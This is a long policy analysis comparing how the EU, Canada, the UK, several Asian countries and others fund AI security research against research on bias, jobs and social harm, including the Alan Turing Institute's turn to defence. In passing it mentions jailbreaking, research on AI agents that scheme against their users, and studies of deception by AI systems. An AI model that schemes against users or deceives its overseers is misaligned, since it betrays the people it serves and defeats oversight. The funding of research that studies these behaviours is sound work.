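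The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the office will add about 40 posts in 2027 to enforce the AI Act, if the EU budget allows. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The technical profiles include specialists in the code's four risks, which the Commission lists before "other risks" to health, rights and society. They also include sociotechnical specialists who can run surveys and experiments on how AI affects society. The Commission does not say how many posts each profile will get, and it reserves the right to change the allocation.

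The AI Office also shares the job with national authorities, which enforce most of the AI Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. This division of labour could justify a small sociotechnical lot if the national authorities can do their part. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, doubts that they can. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that most member states are "almost broke" and lose experts to better-paid jobs at technology companies. Italy and Hungary missed the November 2024 deadline to name the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the act.

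### Canada's institute and its grants

Canada's institute has much less money than the British one and relies more on academics. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That averages about £5 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's planned £60 million. In the 2024 federal budget that created the institute, ministers also promised the same amount to train workers in sectors that AI might disrupt.

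The institute has two streams of research. The National Research Council, a federal agency, leads projects the government requests, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds academics. CIFAR's awards are easier to sort by subject. The table covers CIFAR's first two sets of grants for the institute and the four Canadian grants within the UK's Alignment Project.

| Awards | Subjects | Each award | Total |
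|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "catalyst" projects, 2025 | Mostly technical safety, including alignment through debate, limits on AI agents and automated chemistry laboratories; one on online influence campaigns | C$100,000 for one year | C$1.0m |
| Two "solution networks", 2025 | AI-made evidence in court; bias against dialects | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4m |
| Four Alignment Project grants, 2026 | Loss of control | C$165,000 for one year | C$0.66m |

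The courts project is developing tools to help judges and people without lawyers recognise AI-fabricated evidence. The other network studies AI systems that treat people unfairly for writing in non-standard English. With the project on influence campaigns, these two bring the social share of the awards to about C$1.5 million of C$3.06 million, or 49%.

That social share is much larger than the 13% in the EU tender, but it is based on only three of the 16 projects. It also leaves out the National Research Council's stream, in which the government chooses the subjects and may favour security.

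The Canadian institute supports quite different mixtures of work through different schemes, and the rules of each scheme explain much of the difference. A solution network has to produce something people can use, which suits problems that courts or chatbot users already face. The catalyst grants are for early ideas in a field where many applicants are computer scientists. The Alignment Project accepted only alignment research, so Canada's money there couldn't go to a study of courts.

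### Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India

Australia's government announced an institute in November 2025, to open in early 2026, and committed A$29.9 million to it in a national AI plan that December. Ministers asked it to study both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when they use one. The institute would also help existing regulators apply laws on matters such as consumer protection and fairness. Australia then joined the funders of the UK's Alignment Project, which made research on loss of control one of its early commitments.

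In 2024 Singapore gave the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the additional role of AI safety institute. The centre researches ways to make data and AI trustworthy, and the government had put S$50 million into it in 2022. That money was for the centre as a whole and came before the new role, so it isn't a budget for AI safety. The institute's four areas are testing, safe model design, checks on AI-made content, and governance.

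Singapore's programme is particularly strong in multilingual testing. In late 2024 the country's media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming exercise in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in language models' answers, in English and in regional languages. Singapore also helped lead the international network's joint test in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. This work covers both security risks and social harms, because testing in Malay, for example, can reveal that a model answers dangerous requests it refuses in English or that it insults Malay speakers.

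Japan's institute concentrates on guidance that companies can apply. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity and digital skills. Its 2024 guide to evaluation lists ten things to check in an AI system, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and robustness. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control has its own heading, though a tester could check under toxic output whether a system helps with weapons. The institute has also worked with businesses on safety in health care and robotics.

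South Korea gave its institute a remit closer to AISI's. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. The science ministry asked it to address risks from technical limitations, human misuse and loss of control. It does research, evaluation and policy work, and can draw on a consortium of universities, companies and other research bodies. Korea's framework law on AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives the institute a statutory basis, which its American counterpart still lacks.

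India's institute belongs to a programme whose main purpose is to expand the country's AI industry. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹103.7 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, of which ₹204.6 million (a little under £2 million, or 0.2%) was for "Safe and Trusted AI". Ministers announced the institute under that heading in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners. The mission's first safety projects included work on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI decisions and auditing algorithms. Later ones included detecting deepfakes. India is not among the ten members of the international network, so a comparison limited to those members would miss an institute whose early projects were mostly about social harm and trust.

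### How far mandates explain the differences

The institutes' work broadly matches their formal mandates. South Korea's ministry named loss of control, and the country's institute studies it. India's institute grew out of a programme for wider adoption and supports work on bias and trust. The EU has a legal duty to protect fundamental rights and has paid for a sociotechnical contract. Changes in a mandate are stronger evidence than these matches because the same institute can be compared before and after. The clearest example is AISI, which stopped focusing on bias and gained a crime team when ministers renamed it.

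An alternative explanation is that an institute with a few dozen staff has little reason to repeat AISI's most expensive tests and can contribute more by studying languages or industries that the larger institutes know less well. The international network encourages this kind of specialisation. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the network's third joint exercise, in July 2025. Singapore led a separate strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

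But size can't explain why Korea's small institute has loss of control in its remit while Japan's guide has no heading for it. The choice of host may matter as much. An agency that already advises businesses will find it natural to write guides, and a university centre to do research. Governments usually choose the host and write the mandate together, so their effects are hard to separate.

Mandates poorly predict how much money each subject receives. The AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for addressing both harms to society and cyber attacks, yet the cyber lot is two-thirds larger than the sociotechnical one. In Canada, C$700,000 went to research on dialect bias and C$165,000 to each alignment project under the same broad mandate.

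## Public research on bias, jobs and social harm outside the institutes

When ministers dropped bias as a focus for AISI in February 2025, Kyle told Parliament that his department "addresses these issues in other places". He named the department's work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which ended the following month.

### The two programmes the minister named

DSIT and Innovate UK launched the Fairness Innovation Challenge in 2023, and the data protection and equality regulators advised the winners. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) reports just over £465,000 in funding for four projects, or about £116,000 each. That total is 0.7% of AISI's budget for 2025/26. The Open University, one of the winners, says 75 teams applied, so about 5% succeeded, a slightly lower rate than for AISI's systemic grants.

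The projects produced definite results for little money. A team led by the company Coefficient Systems asked nine language models to rank candidates for various jobs, using CVs that differed only in the names. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to rank women higher for a human resources post and men higher for a software engineering post. A single overall bias score could have hidden this, because the two biases would partly cancel out.

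Researchers at King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. In tests on more than 10,000 patient records, it performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. Women were also under-represented in its training data. The researchers redesigned the model and added clinical guidelines, and clinicians agreed with the new version in about 90% of test cases.

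The Open University found varying levels of gender and disability bias in a system that predicts which students need help. The fourth team, from the Alan Turing Institute, tested a model that judges whether financial news is good or bad. The team found no significant difference in how the model treated richer and poorer parts of the world. The grant was for research on fairness, but the team also found a security weakness. Adding a large number or a strongly positive statement to a text could change the model's judgement, which someone could exploit to mislead investors.

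DSIT published these findings in December 2025 and called them "a strong foundation for future work", but named no successor to the challenge.

Work on AI assurance has grown since Kyle's statement. In September 2025 DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, nearly 24 times the size of the fairness challenge. MLex's *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025) reports that applications would open in the spring and regulators would receive another £2.7 million to improve their knowledge of AI. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the fund is meant to support new ways to check AI systems.

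Those checks could concern bias, reliability or resistance to hackers. There appears to be no published breakdown of spending by subject and no list of awards, so the £11 million is the most the fund will spend on social harm.

### Responsible AI UK

The largest identifiable programme is Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), which Kyle did not mention. It is led from the University of Southampton and has £35 million from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) for research on using AI safely and fairly. By January 2026 it had put more than £17 million into projects (RAI UK, 2026). That sum is over four times the maximum cost of AISI's systemic grants, and the programme supports the official reply more strongly than the fairness challenge does.

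In the same announcement, RAI UK awarded nearly £200,000 to 11 new projects. That averages about £18,000 each, which probably covers only a few months of one researcher's time. Miriam Fernandez, who had led the Open University's fairness project, won one of these grants to study how AI affects the gender pay gap. Other teams are examining AI-generated extremist images, ways to protect privacy when lawyers use AI, and how to measure whether public bodies use AI responsibly.

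Counting all of RAI UK's money as spending on social harm would exaggerate that spending, because some of the 11 projects are more about benefits than harm. For example, researchers at the University of Warwick are working with two NHS trusts to evaluate software that turns spoken consultations into clinical notes, which they hope will save staff time. The four priorities for the awards were sustainability, the costs and benefits of using AI, skills, and engineering.

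The small January awards were for short collaborations, and RAI UK may have been funding larger projects at the same time, so they do not show that the programme was shrinking. Up to £18 million of its £35 million had not yet gone into projects, though some of that must pay for staff and events. RAI UK gives only the running total, not the yearly breakdown that would show whether its research spending was falling.

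### The research councils' wider spending

UKRI plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI between 2026 and 2030, more than on any other area. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* lists "responsible and trustworthy AI" as one of six priorities, but gives no amount for any of them. One per cent of the total would be £4 million a year, so each year's spending would equal the entire systemic grants scheme. Outsiders can't tell whether the true share is below 1% or above 10%, and the unknown amount could outweigh every smaller programme.

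The sums ministers named were mostly for science and computing, including up to £137 million for AI-enabled scientific discovery, starting with new medicines, and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge. Ministers also mentioned BRAID programme researchers working inside DSIT, Ofcom and other public bodies on subjects such as regulation and public trust in AI-generated information, but gave no cost for this work.

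A few schemes are easier to sort by subject. *AI Champions*, a competition for small companies in spring 2026, offered up to £3 million for work on health, advanced materials, basic AI research, or secure AI for national security and defence. It had no category for social harm. In October 2026 UKRI announced 20 new AI fellows, whose subjects range from personalised medicine to clean energy and nuclear safety. These examples suggest that most of the money supports uses of AI, including security, but they are too few to give a percentage.

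### The redirection of the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is the closest thing to a documented case of displacement. In July 2025 Kyle wrote to its chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Sovereign capabilities are technologies that Britain can use without depending on other countries. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quotes Kyle's instruction that "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented to support this renewed focus".

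BBC News' *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that further government investment would depend on the institute carrying out the minister's plan, and that ministers might review its long-term funding in 2026. The Turing is an independent charity, but government grants and contracts supplied about three-quarters of its income in 2024/25. Its leaders agreed on 15 August to do more defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025).

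Days after the letter, a junior minister told MPs that the Alan Turing Institute was handling the change internally (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). That description is hard to reconcile with the letter, which made future funding conditional on the change.

### What the Turing had already cut

The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) places the decisions to close, complete or spin out 78 projects in the year that ended in March 2025, about three months before the letter. Managers chose the 78 after reviewing more than 100 projects. They were following a new strategy and conditions set by their main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, after a review in 2023. The dates don't support Computer Weekly's claim that the letter ended the 78 projects, or UnHerd's (2025) claim that Kyle had told the institute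 to close most of its research programmes.

The Turing's leaders signed that report in December 2025, when they had a reason to present the cuts as their own plan. But the BBC found that the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, had already said in an April 2025 interview that only 22 of 104 projects would continue.

Social harm had also lost priority before Kyle intervened. In 2024 the research council gave the Turing £100 million over five years, and UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists health, the environment, and defence and national security as the subjects it was meant to address. The list did not include research on ethics and society as a separate subject, although the BBC notes that the institute had recently done more of it, including a report on romance scammers who use AI.

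The Turing was also short of money, spending £8.8 million more than it received in 2023/24 and £9.2 million more in 2024/25. At the end of 2024, 93 employees signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. UnHerd, which opposed the staff campaign against the changes, blamed the cuts on the institute's financial problems and said that researchers had long criticised it for having little impact. Projects on online safety and health inequality were among those at risk.

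The table uses figures from the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*.

| Year to March | Government grants | Government contracts | Grants and contracts | Contracts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £32.1m | £5.6m | £37.8m | 15% |
| 2024 | £21.9m | £9.0m | £30.9m | 29% |
| 2025 | £24.2m | £12.9m | £37.1m | 35% |

The Turing's income from government was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, but it included £8 million less in grants and £7 million more in contracts. The Turing's trading company, which handles its defence and security partnership, brought in £14.4 million in 2024/25 and spent £14.1 million. Its contracts therefore largely paid for their own work, which suggests that the change was not a direct swap of open research for defence work. Grants fell most sharply in 2023/24, under the previous government, and then partly recovered.

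The core grant did not shrink either. It was £18 million in 2024/25 and will rise by £1 million a year to £22 million in 2028/29. This makes the letter more relevant to crowding out, because if the grant is already fixed, any money managers move to defence must be taken from other work.

### What happened after the letter

In September 2025 the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she was leaving. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) describes a staff meeting soon afterwards, where Gurr and other leaders reportedly said that work on health and the environment might continue with money from outside government, and that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The account appears to come from unnamed employees, but it fits the annual report, which describes the Turing's work on society and policy as "demand-led"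 while health, the environment and defence have their own programmes.

Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the House of Lords, told Times Higher Education that he would welcome some defence work, but that making it almost the Turing's only subject was "a perversion" of the original mission. He wanted the institute to advise government on ethical regulation. DSIT replied that the Turing relied heavily on public funding, so it was fair for ministers to have a say in its future.

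The following month, the Turing announced a programme to defend power, water and transport networks against cyber attack. One of its tools imitates an industrial control system so that malicious software will reveal what it is designed to do.

Ministers were then asked in the Lords how they would ensure that the new cyber-defence programme did not affect funding for the Turing's non-defence research. In her answer of 12 November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Baroness Lloyd said that health and the environment remained two of the institute's three "grand challenges", and welcomed Gurr's commitment to "doubling down" on defence, security and sovereign capability. She did not mention research on social harm or promise to protect any funding.

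In April 2026, UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science but judged its value for money "not yet satisfactory". The review panel wanted the institute to have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. The shift therefore no longer depended on Kyle, who had left the department in September 2025.

By October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute seemed to have dropped health from its main research areas as well. A job advert in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists these areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental AI research. The institute's London Tech Week entry, *The Alan Turing Institute*, adds critical infrastructure and also omits health. Neither mentions ethics or society. Such summaries can leave out smaller programmes, so they don't prove that work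 on these subjects has stopped. On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" on the panel's concern about costs.

Some research on social harm continues as security research. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Turing's defence programme, used one of AISI's systemic grants to study AI-made falsehoods during riots. Researchers there can study misinformation because it threatens public order. They would find it harder to justify a study of unfair hiring software on those grounds.

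The letter is good evidence that ministers wanted to move resources from other research to defence. The evidence that social-harm research lost money as a result is weaker, because most of the known cuts came before the letter. The letter probably made it harder for such work to return, and may have harmed health research more. Kyle wanted AI tools for national defence, and wrote soon after Britain had accepted a NATO target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security. This differs from the usual account of crowding out, in which social-harm research loses resources to testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which remained AISI's job.

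### Public money before and after February 2025

The table groups the sums by whether officials awarded or promised them before or after Kyle's statement. The money for jobs comes from the October 2026 Budget package, which includes the AI Economics Institute.

| Programme | 2023 to February 2025 | March 2025 to November 2026 | Gap in the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | £0.5m | None | No known successor |
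| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m | None | Exact award sizes |
| Responsible AI UK | Most of £17m, or less | At least £0.2m | Spending by year and subject |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | – | £11m | Awards, and the share for social harm |
| Research on jobs | – | £23m | Possible further £10m a year |
| UKRI's responsible AI priority | Not published | Part of £1.6bn | The amount |
| Turing research on ethics and society | Not published | Not published | Any split by subject |

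The known total did not fall. Even if RAI UK had committed nearly all its £17 million before March 2025, the first column would total about £21 million and the second £34 million. But two-thirds of the second figure is for jobs, and almost all the rest is for assurance. Without the money for jobs, the later total is about £11 million plus an unknown amount from RAI UK, so it could be higher or lower than the earlier total. Many of the later sums have also only been promised and will take years to spend.

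Bias is the area that has most clearly lost dedicated funding, as the only programme in the table devoted to it ended in March 2025. British spending on bias may have risen since then within broader schemes, such as the assurance fund or UKRI's budget, but the government has not published separate figures for it. There is also no separate figure for NIST's research on bias in American budgets.

None of these changes can be firmly linked to spending on AI security. The fairness challenge was a short grant competition that seems to have come to its natural end. Ministers may have chosen not to renew it because their priorities had changed, but no public document links such a decision to AISI's budget. The second phase of the systemic grants disappeared without explanation.

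Reorganisation is a more plausible cause at UKRI than a general shortage of money for AI, which is unlikely because the funder calls its AI budget a record. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) describes a year in which UKRI "ripped up whole budget lines" and angered researchers in fields as distant from AI security as radio astronomy. A small programme on responsible AI could lose its funding in such a reorganisation without any security programme gaining.

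The Turing's latest published accounts end about three months before Kyle's letter, so the 2025/26 accounts will be the first to cover the period after it. If they show core grant money moving from health or social research into defence, they will document a transfer, which no records do in the other cases. To show this, the Turing would have to break down its core grant spending by subject, which its latest accounts don't do.

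## Studies and arguments on whether one kind of research displaces another

An institute's budget doesn't show what it would have spent if one risk had attracted less interest. Researchers have studied two ways one kind of research could displace another: competition for public attention and for scientists.

### Public attention

Some critics argue that warnings about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences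 in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones (threats to humanity's survival) and would matter about as much. Reading about existential risk raised their belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms.

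One result did suggest distraction. In the only experiment with British participants, the headlines about existential risk lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many outcomes, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they repeated the question with 4,800 Americans, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The published figures imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely among Americans, though an effect limited to Britain remains possible.

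The experiments are weak evidence about budgets, because a participant can rate every risk highly, but a minister can't spend the same £1 million on two of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against a "simple individual-level distraction hypothesis" but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

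*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, cites the experiments to support a stronger claim, that worrying about one AI risk usually increases worry about others. The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk also raised people's belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of five. In the last experiment, the effect was smaller and no longer significant after correction.

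One version of the distraction argument holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention from present harms. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, supporters of this version must show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment led people to neglect those harms. But ChatGPT's success may have caused the investment, which may then have caused fear of existential risk. Similarly, a jump in models' hacking ability could lead to both stronger warnings and a larger cyber budget at an institute, even if the warnings had no effect on the budget.

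### How hard it is to change subject

Money for one risk can draw scientists away from another only if they are willing to change topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured this willingness at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The agency sometimes sets money aside for particular topics, often because it has few active grants on them. Myers measured how similar each call for applications was to scientists' earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives two texts a high score when both often use terms that are rare elsewhere. He then estimated how this similarity, the money available and the expected competition affected a scientist's decision to apply.

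Similarity to their past work affected scientists' choice of topic far more than money did. Getting a scientist to move by one standard deviation in similarity, a fairly small change of subject, took a fourfold increase in funding. The abstract of an earlier version, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year. Myers gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be about one standard deviation closer to that work than testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

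This suggests that at an institute with just over 100 technical staff, new money changes the work mainly through new hires. An early emphasis on cyber or biology could therefore last for years after ministers change their minds. But researchers' reluctance to move also protects other fields, because a larger cyber budget is unlikely to draw many sociologists away from studying courts. Competition is more likely over people whose skills suit several risks, such as engineers who build tests for AI agents.

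Myers's fourfold figure may be too high for AI research, because many AI researchers need only computing power and access to a model, while a single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory can cost more than $100,000. The Alignment Project, which listed its problems by academic discipline, also attracted physicists and economists. In Myers's terms, the list made the problems more similar to researchers' existing work, instead of paying researchers to move further from it. AISI could also present research on social harm by discipline.

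Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost of those grants.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who change discipline have a harder time getting into PhD programmes. A reference from somebody who publishes in the new field appears to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work. An institute that wants staff trained in both machine learning and social science may therefore find few of them, even if it offers high salaries.

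Research on people also costs more. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. One such study could use up a whole £200,000 systemic grant. A funder that judged success by papers per pound would therefore favour computational work, even if nobody there thought human studies less important.

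### Two research communities

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers work largely apart. AI ethics here means research on fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on society. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted papers and authors by the keywords they used, then mapped who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field.

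Roytburg and Miller's other results suggest a less complete separation. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, less than the 21.5% connected when the labels were assigned at random.

Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when researchers were assigned to the groups at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide.

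If few people would consider working in both safety and ethics, safety teams are not taking many researchers from ethics. But an institute that recruits through its existing contacts will tend to find people similar to its current staff. Co-authorship can't show where the money went, and Roytburg and Miller decline to judge whether safety research diverts money from work on present harms.

Publication counts offer another check. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts.

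| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| All subjects | 6,946 | 20,160 |

Safety papers increased much faster, but ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of the total rose. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so one subject could grow without displacing another. But at the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, ethics had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025. The counts can't show whether there would have been more ethics papers if safety had grown less.

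### Measuring the money

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that publications and funding seldom rise together, which makes publications a poor guide to funding. Interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. AI companies probably pay for much of that work through salaries, which don't appear in lists of grants. In governance research, by contrast, funding came before publications.

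The same analysis finds that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023. Public institutes' priorities therefore matter more to the field than they once did. But private giving is also growing quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is more than doubling its donations this year and that Macroscopic, another donor, is more than tripling its own. The totals may count some money twice, because donors sometimes give through one another.

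These studies follow the field's total funding or its technical subjects more closely than they follow risks such as bias or job losses. *Trust Issues*, an older study from the Federation of American Scientists, examined a random sample of the US National Science Foundation's computing grants from 2018 to 2022. It estimated that 10–15% of the foundation's AI funding supported trustworthy AI, including about 6% for robustness, meaning reliable performance under unusual conditions or attack. Researchers could help fill the gap by classifying UKRI's AI grants in the same way, without waiting for the government to publish a breakdown.

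### The critics' case

After the British institute changed its name, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", and The Independent reported experts' fears that ministers were "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The legal commentary in Opinio Juris links the change to American priorities, noting that Britain and the US both refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in 2025. It says their institutes "now focus only on security risks".

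The word "only" is too strong. Since the change, AISI has published a large study of political persuasion and a trial of AI at work, and has funded 60 alignment projects. The critics have a stronger case when they object to the exclusion of bias, which AISI had already shown it could measure.

AI Now objected to the quality of testing, and Khlaaf called for "independent safety critical evaluation" of AI systems for defence. Testing a chatbot with a set of questions can't establish that a whole military system is safe, just as testing an engine can't establish that an aircraft is. Spending more on security would not answer this objection if it paid for more tests of the same kind.

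*Whose Safety?* challenges the distinction between catastrophe and everyday harm, arguing that discrimination against Black people in health care, hiring and other areas builds up over many years to a catastrophic effect. It concludes that the line between catastrophe and bias is "not drawn by severity" but by whose harm is at stake. It points to AI companies' safety frameworks, most of which require action when a model's weapons or cyber attack capabilities become too dangerous but have no equivalent threshold for discrimination. NVIDIA's framework is an exception, as it sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee.

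The best reply to the critics comes from that paper's own data. Only 28 of its 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk, compared with 1,778 ethics papers on fairness and discrimination. If universities already study bias but seldom study AI-assisted weapons, a public institute may add most by working on weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because institutes and companies publish many dangerous-capability tests outside conferences. Paper counts also don't show whether either subject has enough money.

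Other critics think institutes already focus too much on risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti wanted Britain to create an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI, and objected to "doubling down" on "narrow AI risk". If ministers took her advice, security and social research could both lose money to promoting AI.

### The defenders' case

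Ministers defended the new focus as a basic duty of the state. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that "the main job of any government is ensuring its citizens are safe and protected". In his letter to Parliament, he described the institute's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications". The founding paper of 2023 had given a more practical reason, that only governments can run tests that depend on very sensitive knowledge.

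There is a reasonable case for public funding of tests that check whether AI models could help someone make a weapon. A charity can't easily compare a chatbot's answers with classified knowledge of how terrorists have tried to make one. A company has little reason to pay for the full protection of people who will never be its customers. Because terrorist attacks with such weapons are rare, waiting for a record of past harm could mean waiting until after a disaster.

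*Whose Safety?* quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who defends a focus on extinction by saying that after it "all these other issues cease to even matter". But a budget decision is about where the next pound will do most good. Even if extinction is the worst outcome, another £1 million for a well-funded subject may achieve less than the first £1 million for a neglected one. Tegmark's argument also gives little support to much of the security work that governments fund, such as fraud prevention.

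Neither the state's duty to protect people nor the need for secrecy explains why an institute should avoid studying bias. A hospital model that misses warning signs in some patients also threatens their safety. AISI already tests leading models, sometimes before their release, and adding a bias test would cost little and reveal no weapons secrets. Early access would give AISI an advantage over universities in finding such problems before the public encounters them.

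The claim that others can fund the remaining research is plausible for some subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact, which is nearly twice the maximum cost of the 20 systemic grants. OpenAI has committed $50 million to causes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity. But these companies have an interest in how people judge the economic effects of their products. Outside funders can also favour research on the same risks as governments do. The Frontier Model Forum's list of grants includes the use of AI to detect biological threats, automated tests for biosecurity and research on AI agents that scheme against their users.

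Ministers could make their case much stronger by naming who will pay for the work AISI leaves out, now that the Fairness Innovation Challenge has ended and the Alan Turing Institute is turning towards defence.

### Methods that serve several risks

Spending on one risk can help with another when both need the same method. AISI, for instance, has used uplift studies for both laboratory protocols and office work. Staff who know how to recruit participants, assign them at random and grade their answers can work on either subject.

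One study can inform two categories at once. A Frontier Model Forum grant supports a Morgan State University project that compares people doing cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Its results could help organisations defend themselves and also show how AI changes the jobs of security analysts.

Testing an AI agent in a simulated attack also shows how long it can work without help, which is useful for predicting which office tasks agents could take over. It does not show how many people would lose their jobs, because that also depends on prices, regulation and employers' decisions.

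Roytburg and Miller propose combining methods. Their benchmark would require a model to resist jailbreaking (attempts to trick it into breaking its rules) and to treat groups of people fairly in the same test. Researchers could also use interpretability tools, which safety specialists developed to look for hidden aims, to trace the source of a model's bias.

A joint test would reveal conflicts that separate tests can miss. *Whose Safety?* identifies published studies in which filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, harmed speakers of African American English. A safeguards team that measures only how much abuse a filter blocks could approve a filter that also blocks a particular group's ordinary speech. Checking for both effects would need extra test questions, but not a separate research programme.

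Testing a model, however, cannot provide the evidence needed to study many social harms. The table compares the evidence used in all the safety and ethics papers in *Whose Safety?* with the evidence used in the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities.

| Evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers | Papers naming Black communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21% |
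| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% | 14% |

One well-known study found that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. To find such a problem, researchers need patients' records and knowledge of how the health system uses the algorithm's scores. An institute that had spent all its money on simulated networks would not have those records or that knowledge.
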